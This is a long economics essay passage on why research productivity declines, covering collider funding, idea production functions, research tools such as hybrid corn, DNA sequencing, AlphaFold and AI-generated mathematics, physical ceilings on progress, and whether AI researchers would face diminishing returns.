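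A straight collider doesn't have to bend the particles' paths, but they pass through each accelerating section only once, so it has to be longer to reach a higher energy. Digging the FCC's tunnel would take about half of the first machine's construction budget, according to Superinteressante, and would mean removing about 16 million tonnes of material. A method that gave particles much more energy per metre could allow higher energies without larger colliders, just as new methods made DNA sequencing far cheaper.

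### CERN's decision and China's delay

On 22 May 2026, CERN's governing council named FCC-ee as its preferred next flagship project, but it has not yet approved construction. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that the council asked CERN's management to draw up a workable funding plan and aims to decide in 2028. The LHC would stop running in 2041.

According to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*, member states would provide half of the 15 billion francs for CERN's proposed successor to the LHC through their regular contributions. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, and private donors have pledged €860 million. About 4 billion francs are still missing. Germany, the largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but opposes using the EU budget for it, and the United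 Kingdom has proposed cutting its particle physics funding by 30 per cent. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about €16 billion, roughly the same sum, and still predicted difficult negotiations.

China had planned a 100-kilometre ring to rival CERN's but has shelved it and put off a decision until 2030. That removes a competitor but also suggests that the price deters even a government with ample money for science.

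### What the money would buy

CERN expects FCC-ee to make about 6 trillion Z bosons, the particles that LEP was built to study, compared with about 17 million at LEP. If FCC-ee costs 12 times as much as LEP did, each Z boson would cost about 1/30,000 as much.

But knowledge of these particles grows more slowly than the number produced. Random error in a measurement shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so about 350,000 times as many Z bosons would reduce it only about 600-fold, and other sources of error might shrink less. Nobody can know in advance whether greater precision will reveal anything new. Particle physics has no agreed unit of discovery comparable to bushels of corn, so the rising price of colliders cannot be converted into a figure for research productivity.

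### When researchers need more equipment

Doubling the number of physicists at CERN would not double the number of collisions available to study. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, which divides spending by researchers' wages, does not account for this limit. At a wage of $100,000, a $10 million budget counts as 100 researchers, whether it pays for 100 people without equipment or for 20 people with $8 million of instruments.

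Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, instead treat research labour and research capital as separate inputs. Their equation, leaving out changes in the productivity of each input, is:

new ideas = [η · K^((ξ−1)/ξ) + (1−η) · R^((ξ−1)/ξ)]^(ξ/(ξ−1))

- K is research capital and R is the number of researchers, both measured relative to a starting level of 1.
- η (eta) is the weight on capital.
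- ξ (xi) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If ξ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. From American data for 1968–2019, Growiec and colleagues estimate that ξ is 0.7–0.8. With η at one third, as in one of their two preferred versions, adding researchers without adding capital has these effects:

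| Number of researchers | New ideas if ξ = 1 | New ideas if ξ = 0.75 | New ideas if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 22 times | 9.2 times | 2.9 times |
| unlimited | unlimited | at most 27 times | at most 3 times |

A small difference in ξ has little effect for a doubling but a large one for very large increases. Even within the estimated range, the maximum rises from 13 times at ξ = 0.7 to 81 times at ξ = 0.8. American data contain no case in which the number of researchers grew a hundredfold while equipment stayed fixed, so the maximum is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

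Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas have not become harder to find and that researchers lack the capital needed to find them, but their data make this less clear. In the revised version of their paper, *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023), research capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and research labour by only 2.1 per cent. Capital appears scarce only after adjusting for productivity, because they estimate that labour became about 1.1 per cent more productive each year while capital became less productive on average. If a given amount of equipment yields fewer ideas than before, ideas may well have become harder to find.

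They also calculate capital by adding up past research investment and subtracting 15 per cent a year for depreciation. That investment includes researchers' salaries, so the result is closer to a stock of accumulated research than to a measure of equipment such as telescopes and computers. They measure output by the number of patent applications, and applications per researcher rose by 1.1 per cent a year. When they instead measure output as applications divided by the stock of existing patents, which is closer to Bloom and colleagues' percentage measure, output per researcher falls by 1.3 per cent a year.

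Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, also finds that labour and capital are complements, but his results suggest that labour is the scarcer input. Non-labour research spending grew much faster than the research workforce, and he attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to that spending. When inputs are complements and one grows faster than the other, growth in ideas slows even if each input keeps growing at a constant rate. If capital grows by 5 per cent a year and labour by 2 per cent, and capital starts with a weight of one third, ideas at first grow by 3 per cent a year. As capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour, adding more of it helps less, and growth in ideas falls towards the workforce's 2 per cent rate.

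The two studies agree that equipment and researchers can't easily replace each other, but they differ on which has held research back. The answer probably varies by field. Particle physicists may wait decades for a new collider, while a laboratory with plenty of automated instruments may lack people who can interpret the results.

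## Have new research tools ever reversed the decline?

Corn breeders, geneticists and structural biologists have all gained tools that made an important step of their work much cheaper or more effective, and mathematicians may now be gaining one. Such tools could in principle offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, but whether they do so for long depends mostly on whether they keep improving.

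### What a single improvement does

Suppose a tool makes all researchers k times as productive and then never improves again, while research effort keeps growing at its usual pace. In the idea production function, the tool multiplies the constant α by k, so technology at first grows k times as fast. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, and growth slows until A^β is k times what it would have been without the tool. Technology then grows at its old rate, but its level is k^(1/β) times as high as it would have been.

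A tenfold improvement therefore roughly doubles the level of technology in the end if β is 3.4, Bloom and colleagues' original estimate for the US economy. If β is 0.2, as for computer chips, the level rises 100,000-fold, unless a physical limit prevents it.

Most of the extra growth comes early. Let n be the growth rate of research effort, and let z be A^β divided by what it would have been without the tool. With λ at 1:

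z after t years = k − (k − 1) · e^(−nt)

Growth at that point is k/z times the old rate. The table applies this to a tenfold improvement. Effort grows by 5.1 per cent a year for the economy and 7 per cent for chips, which is just enough to sustain growth of 1.5 and 35 per cent respectively without the tool.

| Years after the tool arrives | Economy: yearly growth | Economy: technology compared with no tool | Chips: yearly growth | Chips: transistors compared with no tool |
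|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | the same | 350% | the same |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.4 times | 96% | 650 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 times | 63% | 5,200 times |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.8 times | 45% | 29,000 times |
| 40 | 1.7% | 1.9 times | 37% | 75,000 times |
| eventually | 1.5% | 2.0 times | 35% | 100,000 times |

The gap between 2-fold and 100,000-fold is much smaller when measured in time. A tool that makes researchers ten times as productive has the same effect as ten times as many researchers. Research effort that grows by 5.1 per cent a year takes 45 years to grow tenfold, so the tool puts the economy 45 years ahead of where it would have been. For chips, where effort grows faster, the lead is 33 years.

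A new tool does not raise research productivity in the long run, because once growth returns to its old rate, growth divided by effort is the same as it would have been without the tool. A field can benefit enormously from a new method and still show the same decline in research productivity half a century later.

If a tool keeps improving, so that k grows by q per cent a year, the long-run growth rate becomes (n + q)/β. In the example of the economy, a tool that improved by 5.1 per cent a year would double growth from 1.5 to 3 per cent. The same tool could keep growth at 1.5 per cent if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

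Most tools speed up only one step of research, which limits k. If that step takes 20 per cent of a field's budget, a tool that makes it free lets the field do at most 1.25 times as much research for the same money. At a β of 3.4, the level of technology would end up only 7 per cent higher than without the tool.

### Hybrid corn

To make hybrid corn, breeders inbreed separate lines for several generations and then cross them. The offspring grow more vigorously than their parents and yield more than the ordinary corn that farmers used to replant from their own harvest. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches called the technique "the invention of a method of inventing". No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to apply the method again in each region. Iowa's farmers increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from a tenth to nine tenths in about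 four years, while farmers in parts of the South had to wait roughly another decade for suitable seed.

According to US Department of Agriculture records, corn yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s. They then averaged about 34 bushels in the 1940s, 71 in the 1960s, 106 in the 1980s and 147 in the 2000s. Growth rose from almost zero to 3.6 per cent a year between the 1940s and the 1960s, then slowed to 2.0 per cent over the next two decades and 1.7 per cent over the two after that, although yields kept rising by about two bushels an acre a year.

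Early hybrids yielded perhaps 15 to 20 per cent more than the corn they replaced, so the switch alone explains little of the roughly sixfold rise in corn yields between the 1930s and the 2000s. Farmers also began to use far more nitrogen fertiliser, along with herbicides and better machinery. Wheat gives a rough idea of how much these other changes contributed, because American farmers still grow it almost entirely from non-hybrid seed. Wheat yields rose about threefold over the same period. If hybrid breeding accounts for the whole difference, it doubled corn yields over seventy years, or added about 1 per cent a year. This probably overstates its effect, since companies also spent more on corn research.

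Hybrids caused part of that extra spending. Seed saved from a hybrid crop loses much of its vigour, so farmers buy new seed each year, and seed companies can earn back the cost of research. Hybrid corn raised the amount of research as well as its productivity. The productivity gain did not last. From 1969 to 2009, yield growth per unit of seed research fell by a factor of 52.

### DNA sequencing

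The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the price of reading a human genome since 2001. It fell from about $95 million that year to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average. The price fell fastest between late 2007 and early 2012, dropping about a thousandfold as machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once replaced the older method. Over the next ten years it dropped only about 15-fold.

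Sequencing a gene reveals the chain of amino acids that makes up the protein it encodes. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that public databases now hold sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins. Drug companies have made limited use of these sequences. Hill and Stein cite a National Institutes of Health programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, while approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of these. Most research still concerns proteins that scientists knew before they mapped the human genome.

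The number of new drugs per dollar of research spending kept falling during the years when the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, and genetics can explain at most part of the rise in approvals after 2010. A sequence does not show what a protein does in the body or whether blocking it would help a patient. Finding that out takes experiments on cells, animals and people, which have not become thousands of times cheaper, as sequencing has.

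Sequencing also had an indirect benefit that drug counts don't measure. The way related proteins vary across species indicates which amino acids lie close together once the protein has folded. With enough sequences to compare, a computer can use these patterns to predict a protein's shape.

### AlphaFold

A protein's three-dimensional shape largely determines what it does and which molecules can bind to it. Structural biologists usually find this shape by growing crystals of the protein and recording how they scatter X-rays. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Using this and similar methods, researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

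Every two years since 1994, computational biologists have tested their prediction methods on protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The winners' average accuracy rarely exceeded 40 on a 100-point scale until 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, reached nearly 90 in 2020, a score the organisers had long regarded as equivalent to an experimental result. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

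Hill and Stein expected that experimenters might solve fewer protein structures once they could download predictions, but the rate hardly changed through early 2024. More than 60 per cent of the latest structures came from data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Experimenters may have carried on because it is what they are trained to do, but the predictions also have limits. A comparison with about 100 experimental structures found that roughly a tenth of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape rather than its shape when bound to a drug.

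Many experimenters now use predicted structures as a starting point. The easiest way to turn X-ray data into a structure is to begin with the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a known relative than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points.

To measure AlphaFold's effect on other biology, Hill and Stein counted papers about proteins, excluding those that report structures. They compared proteins that had no experimental structure with proteins that already had one, for which AlphaFold revealed little. Papers on the proteins without a structure rose by an average of 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Some of this increase may be work that biologists would otherwise have done on better-known proteins. The 8 per cent of proteins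 with a structure had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the rest accounted for only about 40 to 55 per cent of all papers. Even if none of the increase came at the expense of other proteins, the total number of papers rose by only about 6 to 14 per cent on average.

Hill and Stein have so far found no shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures. They counted laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein, but their estimate is imprecise and leaves out much unpublished work by companies. Biologists may first have to establish what these proteins do.

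AlphaFold2 increased the number of available protein structures more than a thousandfold. It probably cannot do so again, because DeepMind has now published predictions for almost every known protein. Later versions can still become more accurate or cover proteins bound to other molecules.

### Mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly written by an unreleased model. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the 372 were about 9 per cent of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. One manuscript offers a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part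 above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the result would be a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into very small logical steps. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the problems four days after the release, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third came with formal proofs. These figures mean that a computer had checked between about 120 and 160 of the 372 results. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company withdrew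 three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Even a complete Lean proof needs some human checking, because Lean cannot verify that the code states the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed this for the whole collection. The written paper can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

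Claims to have solved open problems have failed before. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how the model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of an online list of the problems had missed. The October 2026 results are much stronger evidence of new mathematics because they have Lean proofs, although the proofs do not show how original the ideas are.

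The cost per result is low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each published result would cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still little compared with a mathematician's salary for a year spent on one problem. But there were some expensive exceptions, since OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the zeta result.

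Computing may also be only part of the input. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem allege that OpenAI used their unpublished ideas and about $15 million of computing power to solve it. OpenAI denies this. If people did much of the work behind a discovery, dividing the result by the cost of computing greatly overstates the AI's productivity.

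Other mathematicians must also understand the results before building on them. One mathematician told Information Age's author that the paper on a favourite problem of his was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking proofs, at least, is becoming faster. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by 9 November the company could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine.

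For its October release, OpenAI applied a new tool to thousands of problems that had accumulated over decades, and the tool solved the ones it could. The model predicts such a burst in the first years after any large improvement, even one that is never repeated, so the release doesn't show how fast mathematics will now progress. The number and difficulty of the problems that later AI models solve will be better evidence of a lasting change.

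### More papers on fewer topics

AI might also speed up individual scientists more than science as a whole. In a study reported by Castellacci and colleagues, Hao and others examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers to subjects that many others already study.

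The threefold difference in papers probably overstates how much AI increases a scientist's output, because ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first. The narrowing is small by comparison, but it suggests that some of the additional work overlaps. If so, the parallelisation parameter λ would be lower than the growth in papers implies.

AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect on research topics, drawing biologists towards proteins that few had studied. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. The difference may arise because a program that needs a lot of existing data favours well-studied subjects, while DeepMind supplied new data on neglected proteins.

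Theoretical models give no firm prediction either. Bazzichi and colleagues describe models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages small additions to familiar subjects and only very capable AI encourages bolder work. Their own model of competing firms can produce the opposite pattern. Firms first use AI to combine more distant ideas, but as AI takes over more research tasks, rivals replace each invention sooner, and firms may return to smaller, safer projects.

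### A higher level or a faster rate

Hybrid corn breeding comes closest to a research tool that raised the rate of progress for decades. Corn yields had been flat for seventy years and then grew for eighty, and hybrid breeding may have added as much as 1 percentage point to yearly growth. But breeders needed much more research to sustain that growth, so research productivity still declined.

AlphaFold2 looks like a one-time gain, large for structural biology and modest so far for the fields that use its predictions. A lasting change in the growth rate requires sustained improvement, and sequencing did keep improving for two decades. But sequencing is only one step in drug research, and the other steps still limited progress.

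Computers had a better chance of reversing the decline, because they improved for even longer and researchers in almost every field use them. But American research productivity kept falling after 1971, apart from a slight rise in the 1990s. It would presumably have fallen faster without computers, so the measured decline understates how much harder research would have become with the tools of 1971.

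Unlike these earlier tools, AI can perform many steps of research, including some that only people could do before, and it is still improving quickly. A tool with these properties could raise growth for decades, especially if it also speeds up its own improvement. But the evidence from mathematics covers only a few months, and the largest measured effect in biology is still a change in which proteins people study.

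## Does rising difficulty point to a ceiling or only to a rising cost?

Research tools have so far slowed the decline in research productivity without ending it. A field might eventually reach a hard limit, such as a law of physics, that no amount of research can overcome, or it might keep progressing forever while each step costs more than the last. It's also possible that one technology reaches its limit while another avoids it. For example, propellers work badly once their tips approach the speed of sound, so propeller planes never flew much faster than 900 kilometres an hour, but jets have flown nearly four times as fast.

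### What β implies

A β above zero means only that the cost rises. The idea production function has no maximum value for A. If the number of researchers stays constant and λ is 1, its solution is:

A after t years = A₀ · (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is the starting level of technology and g is its starting growth rate. The expression in brackets grows without limit, so A does too, though its growth can become very slow. With β at 3 and g at 1.5 per cent, roughly as in the United States, a fixed research workforce would double the level of technology in about 156 years. The next doubling would take another 1,240 years, and the one after that about 10,000. With β at 0.2 and g at 35 per cent, the values for chips, a fixed workforce would still raise the number of transistors a thousandfold in 43 years.

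The equation summarises past data, so it could fail near a ceiling that those data do not yet show. A positive β is therefore evidence of a rising cost, but not evidence for or against a ceiling.

### Why past data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose research is a search for the best technique, as in Kortum's model, but each draw's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected best of K draws is K/(K + 1), which is about 0.91 after 10 draws, 0.990 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in research closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap to 1, but quality can never exceed 1.

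Researchers in this field would still set records as often as those in a field without a ceiling, because the chance that the next draw is a record is about 1/K in both. The ceiling therefore can't be detected by counting inventions, only by measuring the size of the improvements, and only late in the search. The table compares the Pareto distribution used earlier (β = 3) to the same distribution after removing every technique better than 100.

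| Draws so far | Expected best, no upper limit | Expected best, upper limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 135 | 83 |
| 10,000,000 | 292 | 97 |

After 1,000 draws the two cases differ by 1 per cent, even though the ceiling is only about seven times as high as the best technique so far. The difference becomes large only when the field is more than halfway to its ceiling. In practice, economists would find the difference even harder to detect, because each field has only one history and luck affects when new records occur.

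Even an obvious slowdown would be ambiguous, because the measured β rises both as a field approaches a ceiling and when quality follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. Similarly, in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several possible bottlenecks for artificial intelligence and write that it is hard to know which would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

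Some ceilings appear only because of the quantity used to measure progress. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider travel within about 3 metres per second of the speed of light. CERN's proposed proton collider would give protons more than seven times as much energy but increase their speed by less than 3 metres per second. Accelerators have practically reached the limit on speed, but they can still be built to reach higher energies, though doing so has become more expensive.

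### Fields where theory sets a limit

Identifying a real ceiling requires a theory of what is possible. Engineers have had one for heat engines since the nineteenth century. Under the Carnot limit, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The hottest gas in a modern power-station turbine is at about 1,600°C, or 1,873 kelvin. If the surroundings are at 15°C, or 288 kelvin, the limit is 85 per cent.

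The best gas-fired power stations are about 64 per cent efficient, three quarters of that limit, while early steam engines managed about 1 per cent. Engineers can raise the limit with hotter gas, but only if the turbine blades can withstand it. They can also avoid the limit with a fuel cell, which makes electricity from fuel without first turning its energy into heat. But no device can extract more than 100 per cent of a fuel's energy, so efficiency can never again improve 64-fold.

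Error-correcting codes are much closer to their limit. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel has a maximum rate of reliable transmission:

maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

The formula also gives the minimum power needed for a given rate. Codes on spacecraft in the 1970s needed more than twice that minimum. Turbo codes, introduced in 1993, came within 10 to 20 per cent of it, and by 2001 researchers had designed very long codes that came within about 1 per cent. Further research on codes for such a channel can save almost no power. Data rates have kept rising anyway because engineers have used more bandwidth and several antennas, which raises the limit.

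Crop yields have more than one limit. Agronomists define potential yield as what a given variety would produce in a given climate with ample water and nutrients and no pests. Irrigated corn farms in Nebraska have come within about a fifth of it, so better farming alone cannot add much there. Breeders can still raise potential yield by changing the plant, but photosynthesis limits how far. In the group of plants that includes corn, it can store at most about 6 per cent of the energy in sunlight, and the best crops in the group have stored about 3.7 per cent over a season. Farmers could therefore be close to a ceiling while breeders still have room to raise yields.

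The limit for transistors comes from the size of atoms. A transistor's gate switches the current through a short channel on and off. When the channel is shorter than about 5 nanometres, or some 20 silicon atoms, electrons increasingly leak through even when the transistor is off. Names such as "2-nanometre" are marketing labels, and the gates in such chips are still more than 10 nanometres long. If manufacturers could shrink gates from 12 nanometres to 5, and every other dimension in proportion, they would fit about six times as many transistors into the same area. At the historical growth rate of 35 per cent a year, that would take only five years.

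Chip makers have avoided one such limit before. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer under the gate was about five atoms thick and leaked too much current to be made thinner. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a thicker layer of a hafnium compound that controlled the channel just as well. Manufacturers could also avoid the limit on area by stacking transistors in layers, though each layer adds cost and heat.

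β reflects how quickly research has become harder so far, but it can't be used to predict how much further a technology can improve. Chips have the lowest positive β that Bloom and colleagues measured, yet flat silicon transistors are only a few doublings from a hard limit.

New technologies have not stopped the cost of progress from rising across the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new products could still be as productive as ever, if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products. But they think this is unlikely, because a growing population should also put more people to work on new products.

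### Does science itself have an end?

Nobody has a formula like Carnot's for science as a whole. The science journalist John Horgan nevertheless argued in his book *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries are over. His essay *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, from the same year, limits the claim to pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it. He argues that scientists already have a broadly true account of matter, the cosmos and life, which leaves their successors mostly details to fill in. Critics often reply that physicists believed the same in the 1890s, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Horgan answers that this story is a myth, and that a century of rapid discovery may have been a fluke.

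He combines two different arguments. The first is that pure science is near a hard limit if the universe has a small number of basic laws and physicists have found most of them. The second is that some theories are untestable, but his main example is an experiment that is physically possible and too expensive for anyone ever to carry out. To examine the tiny strings that string theorists propose, physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around, about 350 trillion times the length of the Large Hadron Collider's ring.

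In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and Horgan won. The result supports his view of unified theories but is weak evidence about the rest of science. He has since questioned his own premise, writing in *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023) that physicists still cannot agree on what quantum mechanics implies about reality, so their account of it may be due for a revolution. In *The End of Physics?* (2025), he hopes that quantum computers will revive physics but still expects it never to explain why we exist.

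Nicholas Rescher, the philosopher who formulated the principle of increasing effort, denies that scientific discovery has any intrinsic limit. His *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996) compares research to exploration, with ranges of temperature, pressure and energy in place of territory. People first used their own senses to study the conditions around them, but now they have to create conditions ever further from everyday life. Each generation of instruments produces a set of major findings and then stops producing them, so researchers have to build a more powerful and more expensive generation to find more. Absolute zero and the speed of light are barriers that become harder to approach the closer researchers get.

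Rescher argues in *Priceless Knowledge?* that the real limit on science is economic, because people will not be able to afford to perfect it. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tests his principle on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, and finds that it holds except in each field's early phases.

The physicist David Deutsch is far more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he asks whether progress must end or is unbounded and answers that it is unbounded, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2011). He told Horgan, who published their exchange as *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics can prevent people from creating knowledge. He also expects no final theory, because deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems. Horgan had earlier called this hope "delusional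 thinking" in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*

An obvious objection to Deutsch is that a finite amount of matter can store and process only a finite amount of information. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised it, Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about every ten years, so nobody should rely on today's to predict the distant future. He added that even if such a limit exists, people would still choose which ideas to store within it. He attributed the recent fall in research productivity to mistakes in academic culture that people can undo. He thinks that without those mistakes, physicists could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s.

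That explanation is the weakest part of his case, since chip makers and seed companies have also needed far more research for each gain, but his main claim does not depend on it. Deutsch himself says that unlimited horizons do not guarantee progress, so knowledge could be unbounded and each advance could still take more resources than the last, as Rescher argues. Horgan could also be right about basic laws even if invention continues, because inventors can keep combining existing ideas. Of the three positions, Rescher's fits the measured decline best, though the decline does not rule out a distant ceiling.

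### When the number of researchers shrinks

Progress can approach a finite level even if nature sets no limit. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calculates what happens if population falls by a constant percentage each year and the number of people who produce ideas falls with it. If population falls at a rate η, technology approaches this level:

final A = A₀ · [1 + β · g / (λ · η)]^(1/β)

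The table applies his results to an economy whose technology initially grows by 1 per cent a year. The figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Population | β = 0 (Romer's model) | β = 2, λ = 3/4 | β = 3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| falls 0.5% a year | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| falls 1% a year | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| falls 2% a year | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

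If the number of researchers keeps falling at a constant rate, growth ends because the total amount of future research is finite. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, all the work researchers will ever do equals 100 years of work at today's level. Growth ends even if ideas do not get harder to find (β is zero), and a higher β only means that it ends at a lower level. A constant population, even a small one, avoids this because it keeps adding ideas forever.

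Technology approaches its limit slowly. If population falls by 0.5 per cent a year, technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level in the two cases with β above zero. Jones takes the possibility of a shrinking population seriously because women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average in the United Nations data he uses, and a constant population requires slightly more than two. But he acknowledges that groups with large families could eventually reverse the decline. A country can also raise the final level by putting a larger share of its people into research, but this cannot remove the limit while the population keeps shrinking.

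### When a rising cost acts as a ceiling

With a constant population, steady growth would eventually require more researchers than there are people. If β is 3, sustaining growth of 1.5 per cent takes 4.5 per cent more research effort each year. At that pace, researchers would go from 1.4 per cent of a constant American labour force to all of it in about 95 years. Growth would have to slow long before then, unless machines could do the work.

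In some fields, progress could stop sooner because the next step is too large for anyone to fund. A seed company with half the budget can still breed a slightly better plant, but physicists can't make discoveries with a half-built collider. If Rescher is right that each generation of instruments eventually stops yielding major findings, progress may stop almost completely in a field that can't afford the next generation.

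A field can also stop improving because the next improvement isn't worth what it would cost. Bloom and colleagues suggest aeroplane speed as an example of a product with a high β. Airliners still cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour, as they did in the 1960s. Faster passenger flight is physically possible, since Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few travellers would pay what it cost to run.

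Pure science has no customers to judge whether further progress is worth the cost. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, Horgan asks how much people are willing to spend on problems that have resisted every attempt so far, and when they should give up. He thinks governments would probably keep paying for cancer research for a very long time but might not do the same for particle physics. A decision to stop would be easier to reverse than a physical limit, because a cheaper method could make the next step affordable again.

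## Would many fast AI researchers meet the same diminishing returns?

A country can't keep adding human researchers forever. If AI systems could do their work, research effort could grow far faster than the population, because a company can run as many copies of a system as its computers allow. Some people expect this to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Sceptics reply that the number of researchers has already grown many times over without speeding up progress.

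### The sceptical argument

The argument runs in five steps:

1. Research effort has grown exponentially for about a century.
2. Progress has not sped up over that time.
3. The added effort has therefore only offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. AI researchers would work on the same problems and face the same rising difficulty.
5. A large increase in research labour will therefore not make progress explode, even if AI supplies it.

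The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The "singularity" is the moment when a self-improving AI would set off runaway progress. Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, randomly assigning each an importance and a required amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time with equal amounts of effort available, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

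Chollet concluded that contributions fall exponentially, and he used this in a second model, of an AI that improves itself. In this model, each discovery lets the AI work faster but is smaller than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a limit, and its speed levels off.

His simulation doesn't support the constant factor. If contributions fell exponentially, the third researcher would have scored about 120 points, not 246. The scores roughly fit a field in which total achievement grows with the square root of total effort, which corresponds to a β of 2. With that β, progress slows but has no upper limit until the pool of discoveries runs low. The pool in Chollet's simulation runs low because he made it finite. He acknowledged that he had no data to test the model.

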